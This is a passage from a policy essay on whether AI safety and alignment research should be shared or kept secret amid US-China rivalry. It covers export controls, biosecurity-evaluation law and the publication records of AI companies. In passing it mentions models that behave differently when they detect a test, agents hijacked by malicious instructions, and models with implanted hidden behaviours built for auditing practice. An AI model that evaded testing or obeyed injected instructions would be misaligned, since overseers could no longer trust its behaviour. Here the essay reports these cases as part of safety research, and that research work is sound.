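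The rival may also not know that its system is unreliable. CNAS describes an agent trained to reach a coin on an obstacle course. In training, the coin was always at the right-hand end, so the agent learned to go right, and the mistake showed only on courses where the coin was somewhere else. A military system could pass every exercise and then fail in a real crisis. If the United States had a test for such faults and kept it secret, the rival would still deploy its system and trust it too much.

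Aschenbrenner's main historical example is the secrecy around graphite research in 1940. The physicist Enrico Fermi had made new measurements of how strongly graphite absorbs neutrons, which suggested that graphite could be used to build a bomb. His colleague Leo Szilard pressed him to keep them secret, and he reluctantly agreed. The next year Walther Bothe, working in Germany, got the measurement wrong and had no published result to check it against. On Aschenbrenner's account, this led the German programme to take an approach that doomed it. Secrecy helped in that case because Bothe's error kept Germany from getting a bomb, whereas a mistake in alignment might leave a rival with a working weapon that it can't control.

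### Denying rivals a better product

Secrecy can also stop a rival from improving its products, since some alignment methods make models more useful. Rosenblatt lists ten papers in which techniques he associates with alignment improved performance. In one, researchers trained a model to criticise wrong answers, and it became much better at mathematics after about an hour of training on 50,000 examples. But the list also includes a method that searches for better answers to planning problems, which few people would call alignment. The list shows that some methods might be worth keeping secret, but not that alignment research in general is.

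### Does a lead buy time for caution?

Aschenbrenner's most important reason for secrecy is that, like Bostrom, he thinks a lead gives a country time to be cautious. In *The Free World Must Prevail*, he argues that a country with a two-year lead could delay for six months, or move much of its computing power to alignment research, and still finish first. He doubts that close rivals could keep to a safety treaty, because each would gain so much by breaking it. Once the United States was clearly going to win, he would offer China a deal. China would accept rules on safety and the spread of weapons in return for a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise of non-interference.

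This is a good argument for guarding whatever creates the lead, such as model weights and training recipes. Publishing an alignment method doesn't shrink that lead if the method doesn't speed up the rival. It could also reduce a danger that Aschenbrenner himself describes, in which China steals an American model and races ahead without safety precautions. Even a laboratory in a hurry might use a precaution that was already published and easy to adopt.

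Withholding papers also achieves little if a rival can steal the research. Aschenbrenner thought in 2024 that Chinese spies could get into American laboratories very easily, and Alexander believes that most advances in either country quickly spread to the other or are stolen. If they are right, *k* is small, and secrecy mainly keeps alignment methods from friendly researchers. Laboratories would need far better security before they gained much by not publishing.

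The lead may already be too short for Aschenbrenner's plan. A rival can build on open-weight models, which the 2026 Singapore Consensus estimates are at most a year behind the best closed ones.

Even a long lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to improve safety. Amodei doubts that companies in democratic countries would slow down, because so much money is at stake, though he thinks truly compelling evidence of danger might just be enough. Aschenbrenner wrote that no laboratory had shown much willingness to make large sacrifices for safety. An American company that is two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of its nearest American competitor still has a strong reason to hurry.

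## The case for sharing some safety work and withholding the rest

A government or laboratory can decide method by method which safety research to publish and which to withhold. A test for whether a model flatters its users and a test for whether it can help someone make a pathogen are both safety research, but a rival could do much more harm with the pathogen test. The difficulty is making these decisions in a way that doesn't depend on the politics of whoever is in charge.

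*In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?*, by Ben Bucknall, Saad Siddiqui and 20 colleagues, offers a framework for deciding which safety work to share. American universities and companies already have checks for foreign partnerships, such as sanctions lists, the Commerce Control List and government screening of foreign investment. Few of these checks cover what sharing a particular technology would give away, and the framework is meant to fill that gap for AI safety.

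### Four questions about cooperation

Bucknall and colleagues identify four risks of cooperating with a rival, which can be put as questions:

- Would the work advance the frontier, meaning what the best AI systems anywhere can do?
- Would it help the rival more than the country that shares it?
- Would it expose sensitive information, for example about computer networks that the country depends on?
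- Would it give the rival an opening for sabotage, such as hiding a backdoor in jointly written software?

Sharing research can affect the frontier and a rival's position differently. Suppose a jointly developed training method makes every country's models 5% better. It advances the frontier without changing any country's relative position, but a country that could have found the method alone may still object because it wanted to be the only one to benefit. If the leading country instead explains a method it already uses, the rival catches up and the frontier doesn't move.

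Sabotage is mainly a risk when laboratories work together. A laboratory that posts a paper gives its rivals no access to its computers, so it can usually ignore this risk.

### How the four areas compare

The paper applies these questions to four areas of work: verification, protocols, infrastructure and evaluations. It concludes that rivals can cooperate more easily on verification and protocols than on the other two. This judgement rests on arguments and examples, since nobody has measured how much exchanges in each area help a rival.

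Verification means checking a claim, such as how many chips a data centre holds or whether a company trained a model on a particular dataset. Confirming a claim rarely makes a model better, and the parties can agree in advance on how much the checks will reveal. Bucknall and colleagues compare this to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over each other's territory with certified sensors of a fixed resolution. The main risks are side effects. An inspector who counts chips may also see the security system, and a rival that helps write the verification software could insert a backdoor that lets it fake compliance. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the software in the open and paying outsiders to find flaws. They also note that formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to show that a system meets a specification, carries a greater risk of improving capabilities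 because it might reveal properties that the developers didn't know about.

Protocols are agreed procedures that set out, for example, what counts as an AI incident, who must be told about it, and how dangerous a model has to be before its developer stops. Agreeing on them mostly means writing down what everyone already knows, so the rival learns little. The danger is more political, because states and companies use standard-setting to favour themselves, which may harm the science. According to the paper, Chinese misuse of the process is the exception, and the most influential standards bodies still work well.

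Infrastructure for safety research, such as computing clusters and software packages, is harder to share because it has so many uses. A cluster that runs safety experiments can also train a harmful model, and a partner could tamper with shared software. Some infrastructure carries much less risk, such as Inspect, the British government's software framework for running evaluations. Inspect probably reveals nothing sensitive, and governments can share it without sharing the tests they run on it.

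Evaluations measure abilities without directly improving them, but evaluators also develop ways to get the best performance out of a model. For example, telling models to "think step by step" greatly improved their results on many tasks, and some developers later built the instruction into their reasoning models. A test for a dangerous ability can also guide someone trying to create that ability. Sharing a test for false or biased content carries much less risk.

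The ratings of whole areas are therefore only a rough guide. The paper counts standards for protecting model weights as protocols, but discussing them in detail could reveal weaknesses in a laboratory's security. A bias test would be safer to share, even though it belongs to an area with a worse rating. Bucknall and colleagues also say that rivals needn't avoid cooperating on infrastructure and evaluations.

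### What the ratings leave out

The paper deliberately doesn't investigate how useful cooperation in each area would be, and the safest exchanges may also be the least useful. An agreed definition of an AI incident reveals almost nothing, but it won't prevent many accidents by itself. ChinaTalk's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* ranks topics for US-China talks by feasibility and value together. It places the risk that AI models could help people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons near the top, but this is also one of the riskiest subjects on which to exchange tests.

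Sheehan (2026) writes in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China* that if a technique makes a model 25% safer and 2% more capable, Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt it. Suppose, as in the earlier comparison for publishing, that an accident in the rival country has a 2% chance of happening and would cost the home country $1 trillion. If "25% safer" means that the chance falls to 1.5%, and the rival is certain to adopt the technique, sharing saves the home country an expected $5 billion. Sharing is then worthwhile if a 2% gain in the rival's capabilities costs the home country less than that. Nobody can estimate that cost with much confidence, but an official who tries to will have to consider both the benefits and the risks of sharing.

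### RAND's more cautious proposal

*How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025), by the American research organisation RAND, suggests that avoiding cooperation on technical matters may be the "safer bet" for engaging with China without spreading technology. American officials could instead discuss frameworks for managing risk, "red lines" for dangerous behaviour, incident reporting, and how to run a government safety institute. They might also learn from China about incident reporting, which all three of its AI regulations at the time required in some form. RAND thinks these contacts could make deeper cooperation possible later, as earlier contacts with the Soviet Union made it possible for the United States to share coded locks for nuclear weapons.

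RAND and the Bucknall paper both favour cooperation on protocols and incident reporting, and both warn that evaluations and training on human feedback can improve capabilities. Two of Bucknall's co-authors worked at RAND.

RAND decides what is safe to share by separating technical from non-technical subjects, while Bucknall and colleagues ask what a particular exchange would reveal or make possible. The difference is clearest for verification research, which is highly technical. RAND's rule counts against sharing it, but Bucknall and colleagues consider it one of the best areas for cooperation. RAND would also generally avoid sharing technical work on infrastructure and evaluations, whereas Bucknall and colleagues would look for the low-risk parts.

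RAND also considers risk compensation, which none of the four questions covers. It warns that "seatbelts and brakes" for AI could help Chinese organisations drive faster, and concedes that sharing some non-technical knowledge could have the same effect.

RAND's rule is easy to apply, but it doesn't distinguish between a way of counting chips and a way of getting the best performance out of a weapons-related model. It is also stricter than what American officials now say they want. Before President Trump met President Xi in Shenzhen in November 2026, The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported that the two countries would use a new dialogue to share testing methods and set up the incident alert system proposed in September. The alert system fits RAND's proposal, but testing methods are part of evaluations, which Bucknall and colleagues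 consider one of the harder areas.

Others would share more. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* proposes that the two countries exchange their best techniques for reducing specific risks, including alignment and ways of keeping models inside safe environments, without requiring either side to offer anything in return. Sheehan is more careful about technical detail. If an exchange seems too risky, he would discuss broader approaches to testing instead, and he would limit unofficial meetings of experts to less sensitive subjects.

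### Three cases

The four questions are easier to answer for particular methods. Bucknall and colleagues discuss compute verification directly, but they don't rate interpretability and say little about biology, so many of the answers for those two cases are inferences from their reasoning.

**A method for verifying training compute.** Suppose two governments agree to limit the computing power used to train any one model, and each wants to check that the other is complying. According to the paper, a method for measuring a training run's compute probably won't advance the frontier, and it needn't help the rival much because the parties can restrict what it checks. The bigger risk is revealing sensitive information, since designing the method may require detailed knowledge of the chips. Some proposed designs, however, work with any chip.

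Cryptography doesn't fully solve this. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) discusses zero-knowledge proofs, which are meant to show that a computation was done correctly without revealing private details. It finds that earlier work applying these proofs to AI didn't hide the model's architecture, which developers often treat as highly secret. Someone could also sabotage the proof software with a backdoor, as with other verification software.

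The method may also fail to catch cheating. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) points out that a state could split a large training run among several small data centres, or disguise training as the ordinary use of a finished model. Publishing a method presumably helps cheats find such gaps, but it also helps other researchers find them, and a government that planned to cheat would study the method anyway. The reasonable choice is to share the method and keep the details of particular data centres confidential.

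Suppose an American company writes an interpretability tool that finds the activations behind a model's answers, and wants to release the code with examples from its own best model. The Bucknall paper would treat the tool as infrastructure. By its reasoning, the tool might help developers build more capable systems, but probably not by much, because many research tools already exist. RAND is more worried. It reports that interpretability discoveries have in a few cases inspired more efficient model designs, which are especially useful to Chinese developers with limited access to advanced chips. Judging how often this happens requires evidence about capability spillover.

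Bucknall and colleagues are somewhat reassured that partners who share infrastructure can more easily notice what each other is doing. That wouldn't apply here, because a Chinese laboratory could download the program and use it in private. The examples could reveal how the company's model is built, but examples from an open-weight model would avoid this. Publishing the code gives a rival little chance to sabotage the company. The recipient takes a greater risk, because it would be running a rival's program on computers that hold its own model weights. If it refuses, the program won't make its models safer. The company should therefore release code that others can inspect, demonstrate it on an open-weight model, and withhold the examples from its own model.

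Suppose a laboratory tests models for biological weapon knowledge using 500 questions about difficult steps in work with dangerous pathogens, and also has expert answers and the prompts that make models perform best. Taking the test doesn't improve a model. But RAND warns that developers could use a test of hacking ability to train a model to hack, and they could likewise train one on these questions and answers. The prompts could directly help a rival improve the performance of its models.

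The test questions are probably sensitive because they show which steps experts find hardest. Terrorists could use that information too, a danger that can easily be missed when the focus is on a rival state. A written test offers little opportunity for sabotage, but testing models together would offer more, since each side might need access to the other's models and evaluation systems.

The laboratory shouldn't publish the whole test, but parts of the work may be safe to share. Singer (2026), one of Bucknall's co-authors, suggests a similar approach to talks between governments in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*. Singer would have the United States and China discuss how to organise red-teaming without sharing specialist biological knowledge or their methods for getting sensitive data out of models.

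### Sharing part of a result

Singer's proposal is an example of sharing a method without its data. A Chinese laboratory could learn how to set up a biological test and ask its own biologists to write the questions, but outsiders couldn't reproduce the American results. A secure environment could address this by letting a developer run a test without seeing the questions. Bucknall and colleagues report that early prototypes suggest this is possible, and the 2026 Singapore Consensus calls for more research on secure evaluation by third parties. Both sides would have to trust the environment, so progress on evaluations partly depends on progress on verification.

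Delayed release gives the home country a head start. Chinese researchers may discover most American methods eventually, but RAND argues that a lead of even a few months could matter, especially if AI progress speeds up. RAND doesn't propose delaying publication, but its argument could support doing so. The cost of a delay depends on when the method would prevent accidents. If the $10 billion saving in the earlier example builds up evenly over two years, a six-month delay gives up $2.5 billion, so the head start would have to be worth more than that to justify the delay. A delay makes more sense for a method designed for future systems than for one that fixes a fault in models people already use.

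A laboratory can also share its work with a vetted group. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (2025) argues that collaboration can reduce hostility between AI companies and give each a stake in the others' safety. Members could exchange details they would never publish, provided they stayed within competition law. But a group that excludes Chinese laboratories does nothing directly to make Chinese systems safer, and admitting them would mean sharing its results with China. The group would probably leave out small developers as well. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025) warns that a "club" of advanced states could deepen global inequality, a criticism that people also make of the nuclear regime.

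Restricted sharing also creates a legal problem, because the public-domain exemption doesn't cover it. If the government added the method to the control list, the company might need licences to share it with the group's foreign members.

### Who decides, and by what habit

The officials who decide what to share have an incentive to withhold. An official who approves the release of a method that later turns up in a Chinese weapon may lose her job. If she withholds a method that would have prevented an accident in China, nobody may ever connect the accident to her decision. She could work through all four questions and still find a reason to refuse every time, particularly since none of them covers the benefits of sharing.

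Politics and a lack of expertise make this worse. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) notes that elections often disrupt safety policies when new leaders put competitiveness ahead of cooperation. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* warns that without agencies able to evaluate models and act on what they learn, the US-China talks will produce "a channel rather than a process". Singer wants AI companies to help governments decide what is too sensitive to share, but recognises that they have their own interests. A company might call a method a security risk because it hopes to sell it.

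The best reply is that publishing everything and guarding everything also require someone to decide. If all safety research must be public, someone still has to decide whether a new training method counts as safety or capabilities research, and a policy of secrecy requires someone to choose which results are worth guarding. To answer the four questions, the decision-maker must at least explain what would leak and how the rival could use it, rather than just assert that publication would help China. Other experts can then challenge that explanation.

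Bucknall and colleagues don't set out a procedure for making these decisions, but a few rules would make reviewers less likely to decide out of habit. Reviewers could set an end date for any restriction, record the expected gain in safety next to the risks, and approve publication unless they can name a specific harm. They could also leave low-risk cases to researchers. China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* finds that joint research on AI governance intensified even while the two governments failed to coordinate on regulation, standards or enforcement. But researchers have their own bias, since their careers depend on publishing, so they shouldn't have the final say on something like the pathogen test.

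## Whether governments have restricted safety research

Officials have an incentive to withhold safety methods, but that doesn't show that they have done so. Governments have restricted a good deal of AI technology since 2025. The relevant questions are whether those restrictions covered any safety research and whether the national competitiveness framing caused them to.

The best evidence would be a control that names safety techniques, such as a licence requirement for unpublished methods of detecting deception. The evidence would be stronger if officials gave a competitive reason for the control, for example to keep a rival from fielding military agents it could trust. The control would also have to come after officials began to describe alignment as an advantage, and it should have no other obvious trigger.

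Stated reasons and timing are weak evidence on their own that a government restricted safety research to protect a national lead. Officials seldom admit to that motive, and a control can follow a speech about competition without resulting from it. A control that names safety techniques is stronger evidence, since a government can restrict models for competitive reasons without restricting the methods that make them safe. A control on models can still hinder safety research, because researchers often have to run a model to study it.

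### The American rule on model weights

A week before President Biden left office in January 2025, the US Commerce Department issued a rule called the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion. Most of it concerned where companies could send advanced chips, but it also created the control-list entry for model weights that the Bureau of Industry and Security has since removed. According to Caixin Global's *Detailed Explanation of New U.S. Export Controls on AI Chips* (2025), exporters needed a licence for the weights of models trained with more than a set amount of computation, with exceptions for American allies. The threshold was 10²⁶ operations, meaning individual additions and multiplications.

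The entry applied only to closed-weight models, so anyone could send published weights anywhere. The rule also exempted closed models weaker than the best open one, because requiring a licence does little good when a foreign buyer can download something better. Each new open model that surpassed the previous best would therefore have narrowed the control.

The Commerce Department justified the rule on grounds of national security and foreign policy, according to a translation in *人工智能扩散框架* (2025) by CCID, a think tank under China's industry ministry. The department also hoped to create a secure system of AI suppliers and users that the United States and its allies could trust. That aim was partly competitive, but it concerned chips and models. An American company could still publish in full how it had trained a model to refuse dangerous requests, because the entry listed model weights and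 not training methods.

The timing doesn't fit well either. The rule came three months before Amodei's essay on interpretability and six months before the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. The idea of alignment as an advantage already existed, and a Biden memorandum of October 2024 had made American leadership in safe AI a national security aim. But the Trump administration, which took up the idea most openly, dropped the rule out of concern for competitiveness. On 13 May 2025, two days before most companies had to comply, the Bureau announced that it would rescind the rule, arguing that it would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status.

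If the rule had survived, it would have hindered mainly foreign safety researchers who needed the weights of the best closed models. Few people of any nationality outside the companies that develop these models get the weights, so the harm to safety research would probably have been small.

### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The order that the US government imposed on Anthropic in June 2026 covered less, but its exclusions were much harsher. Xinhua reported that it barred all foreign nationals, including those on Anthropic's own staff, from accessing two models until 30 June.

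Because the order concerned models, a Canadian interpretability researcher at Anthropic could still have read the company's papers and discussed them with anyone. But if she was studying whether one of the two models behaves differently when it detects signs of a test, her project would have stopped, because she could no longer run the model or record its activations. An American colleague might have taken it over, though he would have needed her to explain what she had found so far. As Xinhua described it, the order would also have barred foreign evaluators, such as those at the British government's AI Security Institute, from using the models.

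The order lasted less than a month, and nobody has measured how much work it interrupted. Its breadth doesn't settle whether the motive was competition with China. A government worried mainly about China has little reason to exclude British and Canadian alignment researchers, but a blanket bar is quicker to impose than one that sorts employees by nationality.

The episode matters mainly because it shows that a state can interrupt safety research on a particular model by restricting access to the model, without adding any method to a control list. In a field that recruits worldwide, a restriction by nationality can immediately remove a large part of a team.

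### China's draft list

China's measure covers far more technology. On 16 October 2026, China's Ministry of Commerce (2026) and Ministry of Science and Technology published Announcement No. 48, a draft revision of the catalogue of technologies that exporters may not send abroad or may send only with a licence. It adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and solar power. The ministries group the 23 AI technologies under large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing.

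The draft would prohibit the export of 14 technologies across the three fields and restrict the export of 26. The journalist Rong (2026) described the technical thresholds in *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球*, an article for the magazine South Reviews. The table combines these thresholds with two cyber items that the Ministry of Commerce gave as examples.

| Technology | Prohibited | Restricted (licence needed) |
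|---|---|---|
| Large models | Models that offer services after training on China's "core data" | Models that offer services after training on "important data"; core technology of models with at least 10²⁶ operations of training, at least 2 trillion parameters, or a place in the world's top ten |
| Agents: planning | High-performance agents of any kind built mainly for critical infrastructure, defence or core government work | Splitting a task into 20 or more steps with 80% accuracy, and completing 90% of the steps |
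| Agents: teamwork | As above | At least 60 agents working at once, taking no more than twice as long as one agent, with 85% consistency |
| Agents: tool use | As above | At least 200 outside tools, with 90% accuracy in choosing among them and 90% success in combining three or more |
| Chips | None | Design of processors, flash and memory chips that meet criteria such as manufacture at 14 nanometres or below |
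| Computing clusters | None | Ways of connecting and running clusters of 10,000 or more accelerator chips |
| Cyber | AI that generates and mutates malicious code | AI-assisted discovery of software vulnerabilities |

Another restricted category covers agents that make fast decisions in changing conditions. An agent is restricted only if it meets several criteria together, including a response time of 200 milliseconds or less and a better score than 90% of humans on standard games. Rong reads this as a control on military technology that could also apply to the systems behind game-playing AI.

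The compute threshold for models is the same as in the abandoned American rule. Three Chinese models, Kimi K3, Qwen3.8-Max and ERNIE 5.0, have more than 2 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up their weights. The control does not apply to the open versions of the first two because their developers have published them, but ERNIE 5.0 is closed and would need a licence. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and would be covered because of its top-ten ranking if its weights were not also public.

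Selling access to a model doesn't count as exporting it. The Securities Times's *《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》拟修订，增列三大领域40项技术* quotes a Ministry of Commerce spokesperson as saying that foreigners may continue to use even restricted models through apps, websites and programming interfaces. Installing a restricted model on a foreign customer's computers counts as exporting it. A Chinese company that installs one on its own cloud servers abroad can get an automatic licence, which the government grants more or less as soon as the company files for it.

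#### Published work and joint research

The draft excludes technology already in the public domain through open-source release, academic papers or similar routes. A Chinese researcher who has published a lie detector for language models can therefore send the paper and code to anyone, whatever the final list contains.

For work that is about to become public, the Chinese ministry describes no general exemption like the American one for fundamental research. Instead, it offers automatic licences for several activities, including open-sourcing AI technology, joint research that uses foreign resources and work on international standards. Someone releasing a listed technology for the first time would therefore have to file with the government. Yuyuan Tantian's *“中国AI禁令”是怎么回事* (2026), a commentary from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, reports that DeepSeek and MiniMax have registered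 under the interim rules and then proceeded with open-source releases and foreign licensing.

The filing seems to be a formality for now, but it gives the state a chance to stop a release. A future government could stop granting some licences automatically without rewriting the list.

Under the draft, members of the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed in 2025, would also get easier terms for exports needed for training programmes, shared technology and joint rule-making. A member might get an unpublished Chinese testing tool on better terms than a non-member facing the same danger. Yuyuan Tantian criticises American policy for sorting countries into camps, but favouring members of a Chinese-sponsored organisation also does this to some extent.

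#### Whether the draft covers safety methods

The announcement, the ministry's answers and Rong's account of the thresholds mention no item on alignment, interpretability or safety testing. Together they don't name all 23 AI items, so this is good evidence, but not proof, that no such item exists.

Some items on the restricted list could still cover safety work. To test whether its model can break into computers, a laboratory gives it tools for finding software flaws. If the laboratory shared those tools with a foreign partner before publishing them, it might be exporting AI-assisted vulnerability discovery, which is on the list. The entry for the "core technology" of large models is vaguer. Developers make these models usable partly by training them on human feedback, so an official could decide that an unpublished alignment method was part of the core technology of ERNIE 5.0. A method that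 worked on any model would be harder to fit under the entry.

#### Reasons and timing

The ministry's spokesperson called the revision routine and said that it wasn't aimed at any country. The ministry gave mostly safety reasons for the AI items, saying that terrorists or other hostile groups could use AI-written malicious code against power networks or government systems, and that China wants AI to remain under human control. It therefore presents restrictions on capabilities as a safety measure, whereas the concern in this section is that competition could lead governments to restrict safety methods.

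Other accounts discuss competition more openly. OODA Loop's *China weighs tighter export controls on AI models and chips* describes earlier consultations in which regulators asked AI and chip companies how to stop the West from acquiring China's advanced technology and best start-ups. Chinese analysts quoted in Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) want to prevent core technologies from leaving the country. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) also links the controls to competition with the United States. A competitive motive is therefore plausible despite the official denial, but these accounts are about keeping models, data, chips and companies in China.

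The timing of the new controls suggests a link to Manus, a start-up that had built a popular AI agent in China. Manus moved its headquarters to Singapore in mid-2025, and in December Meta announced that it would buy the firm for at least $2 billion. Chinese regulators opened an investigation within two weeks and blocked the deal in April 2026. In August, Manus announced that it would stay independent. Rong argues that the case did much to bring about the new controls. The interim rules are consistent with this argument, because they require exporters to register before they transfer a listed technology abroad, license it for use abroad or let a foreign party take over its owner. Yuyuan Tantian's report that officials began work on the draft in the first half of 2026 is also consistent with it.

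The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. The ministries don't appear to have issued a final catalogue by early December, and registration continues until they do.

### How export law hampers biosecurity evaluations

The best-documented obstacle to safety research comes from long-standing US export law. When a company tests whether its model could help someone build a biological weapon, the evaluators write prompts about dangerous pathogens and record the answers. The law controls some of that information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains how an evaluation can break the law even when everyone involved works for American companies in the United States.

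Commerce Department regulations cover unpublished information on producing pathogens such as Nipah virus, and State Department arms regulations cover information on agents modified for military use. The deemed-export rule applies under both, even to a conversation with a foreign colleague in the next office.

Suppose an evaluation team in San Francisco includes a Canadian virologist and a Brazilian one. If the model produces unpublished instructions for growing Nipah virus, the team can probably show them to the Canadian without a licence, because Canada belongs to the Australia Group, whose members coordinate their controls on chemical and biological technology. The team would probably need a licence to show them to the Brazilian, because Brazil isn't a member. If the model also explains how to turn anthrax spores into a weapon, the arms rules may apply, and then the team needs permission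 to share that explanation with either virologist. Canada has some exemptions under those rules, but they don't cover controlled information about biological agents.

Permission can take a month or more, while companies try to finish their evaluations within weeks. According to Bloomfield and colleagues, a company can delay its product, restrict the testing to Americans and lose some of the best experts, or risk penalties. The Commerce Department also forbids Americans to do anything they know may assist the development of biological weapons, anywhere in the world. An American tester who gets a model to describe such a weapon is trying to prevent its use, but she may still wonder whether she has broken the rule. Bloomfield and colleagues argue that she hasn't, and ask the Department to confirm it.

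The exemption for published work offers little help with dangerous test questions. A company could free its questions from the Commerce Department's controls by posting them online, but terrorists could then read them. Export law therefore most restricts those who want to share a dangerous test with a few trusted foreigners, the approach that Bucknall and colleagues' reasoning favours.

The article shows how the law could obstruct an evaluation, but it documents no case of a company cancelling or weakening one for this reason. Its best evidence is an October 2025 submission to the White House in which OpenAI listed export controls among the "regulatory roadblocks to safety testing". OpenAI asked for a general authorisation to test for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks without applying for individual licences. Such an authorisation would save the company money, though that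 doesn't invalidate its complaint.

The rules may also do some good by giving developers a reason to test models thoroughly before release, since a developer might be responsible for an illegal export if its public chatbot gives controlled biological information to a foreign user. Bloomfield and colleagues therefore want to keep the controls and add narrow exceptions for approved evaluators, with staff screening, records for the government to inspect and regular audits. They also want the agencies to promise quick decisions on licences for evaluations.

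Governments wrote these controls to stop the spread of weapons, long before anyone described alignment as a national advantage, but the controls also restrict safety research. They therefore belong in an account of restrictions on safety research, but not as effects of that framing.

### Distillation and the limits of joint testing

American complaints about distillation, which means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one, affect safety cooperation less directly. In January 2025 David Sacks, then the White House AI adviser, said there was substantial evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had distilled OpenAI's models.

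The accusation complicates proposals for the two countries to test models together, because testing a model and distilling it can look much the same from outside. Evaluators and distillers both send a model thousands of hard questions and save the answers, but distillers then use the answers as training data. The model's step-by-step reasoning is the most useful record for both, since safety researchers read it for signs of deception and distillers copy it to teach a weaker model how to solve problems.

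An American company could limit how many questions Chinese evaluators ask its model and hide the model's reasoning from them. This would give away less training data, but the evaluators would learn less about whether the model was safe. The two sides could also discuss how to design a test and each run it on their own models, which avoids the problem.

The dispute does not appear to have blocked talks on safety, since the two governments agreed to talks on AI more than a year and a half after Sacks made his accusation. Distillation is more likely to affect what the talks can cover than whether they take place.

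### New mandates for the safety institutes

The emphasis on competitiveness has more clearly affected the government bodies that test AI. In June 2025 the US Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. The Center still tests models for dangerous abilities, but its duties now include assessing rival countries' AI and opposing foreign regulation that the Commerce Department considers burdensome to American companies. Britain had renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute that February. The government said the institute would concentrate on threats such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not deal with bias or freedom of speech.

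A new mandate can reduce safety research without making any of it secret, because staff who assess foreign models have less time for other work. The evidence on openness is fairly reassuring, though. The British institute started its international fund for alignment research after changing its name, and it still gives away Inspect, its evaluation software.

The American Center published a comparison of DeepSeek's models with American ones in the autumn of 2025. One finding was that agents built on DeepSeek's models were much easier to hijack with malicious instructions. Lutnick presented the results as a sign of American dominance. Framing AI as a national competition can therefore encourage a government to publish safety results, at least when they make a rival look bad. It is unclear whether the Center would be as quick to publish a test that American models failed and Chinese models passed.

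### Talks between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026, the United States and China agreed on a dialogue that is meant to cover testing methods as well as incident alerts. Testing methods are safety knowledge, and a government determined to keep it from its rival would be unlikely to arrange meetings about it. The agreement is therefore the strongest official evidence against a general policy of withholding safety knowledge.

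The two sides have made little concrete progress so far. The summit that followed produced no formal agreement, and the alert system was still only a plan when the presidents were about to meet again in November. An agreement to share testing methods also doesn't settle which methods each side will share. They could exchange general advice on running a test and withhold everything that makes the test work.

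The talks also depend on trade relations, and either side could suspend them over a dispute about chips or solar panels. China Money Network's *China Proposes New Export Controls on AI Technology Amid US Trade Truce* (2026) reports that, after Xi's visit to the United States, the two governments agreed at the same time to start discussions on AI and to cut tariffs on $30 billion of goods. A few weeks later, China published its draft list. Wendy Cutler, a former American trade negotiator, saw this as a sign that the trade truce was fragile and warned that Washington might soon respond with restrictions of its own.

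The Chinese government doesn't seem to regard the draft and the dialogue as contradictory. In the answers printed by the Securities Times, the spokesperson said China wanted to work with other countries on the risk of AI spreading or escaping control. A government can restrict its models and also discuss their dangers without being inconsistent, as the United States did in 2026.

### How far the evidence supports the charge

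There is considerable evidence that governments have sought to restrict AI models. The United States and China have both tried to control exports of advanced models, and competition plausibly played a part in both cases, although officials preferred to cite security. A change in how officials talk about safety does not explain the timing of the American rule on model weights well, and that rule never took full effect. Such a change fits the timing of China's draft controls better, but the attempted sale of Manus is a simpler explanation.

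The evidence that governments have restricted safety knowledge is weak. None of these measures is known to name an alignment or interpretability technique, and no official has publicly defended any of them as a way to deny such techniques to a rival. The harm to safety research that can be traced comes from rules with other purposes, namely old controls on weapons information and an order about who could use two models. A government might classify its own alignment research and never mention it, so the lack of public evidence is less informative about defence and intelligence agencies than about export control, where the lists have to be public for companies to obey them.

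## What companies and academics publish and withhold

A company's decision not to publish leaves no public trace, but outsiders can count what it does publish, and employees sometimes tell journalists about papers that managers held back. This evidence gives a fair idea of how open the leading developers are, but is much less useful for judging their motives.

### What the developers publish

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades nine AI companies on safety, counts their technical publications on extreme risks. The count includes research on interpretability, tests for dangerous abilities, and ways of supervising very capable models. It excludes research on capabilities and hallucination, as well as the reports companies release with new models.

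| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | January to May 2026 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 7 | 11 | 20 | 8 | 46 |
| Google DeepMind | 13 | 11 | 9 | 7 | 40 |
| OpenAI | 2 | 12 | 9 | 5 | 28 |
| Meta | 0 | 5 | 1 | 3 | 9 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek, Mistral, xAI and Z.ai | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Anthropic publishes the most and often releases working tools. Its *Alignment Science Blog* lists two open-source programs from late 2025. Petri uses AI agents to create test situations for other models, and Bloom generates tests for whatever behaviour a researcher wants to measure. In March 2026 the team released AuditBench, a set of 56 models in which it had implanted hidden behaviours so that other researchers could practise finding them. The blog also carries early results that the team doesn't think deserve a full paper, and these would be easy to keep private.

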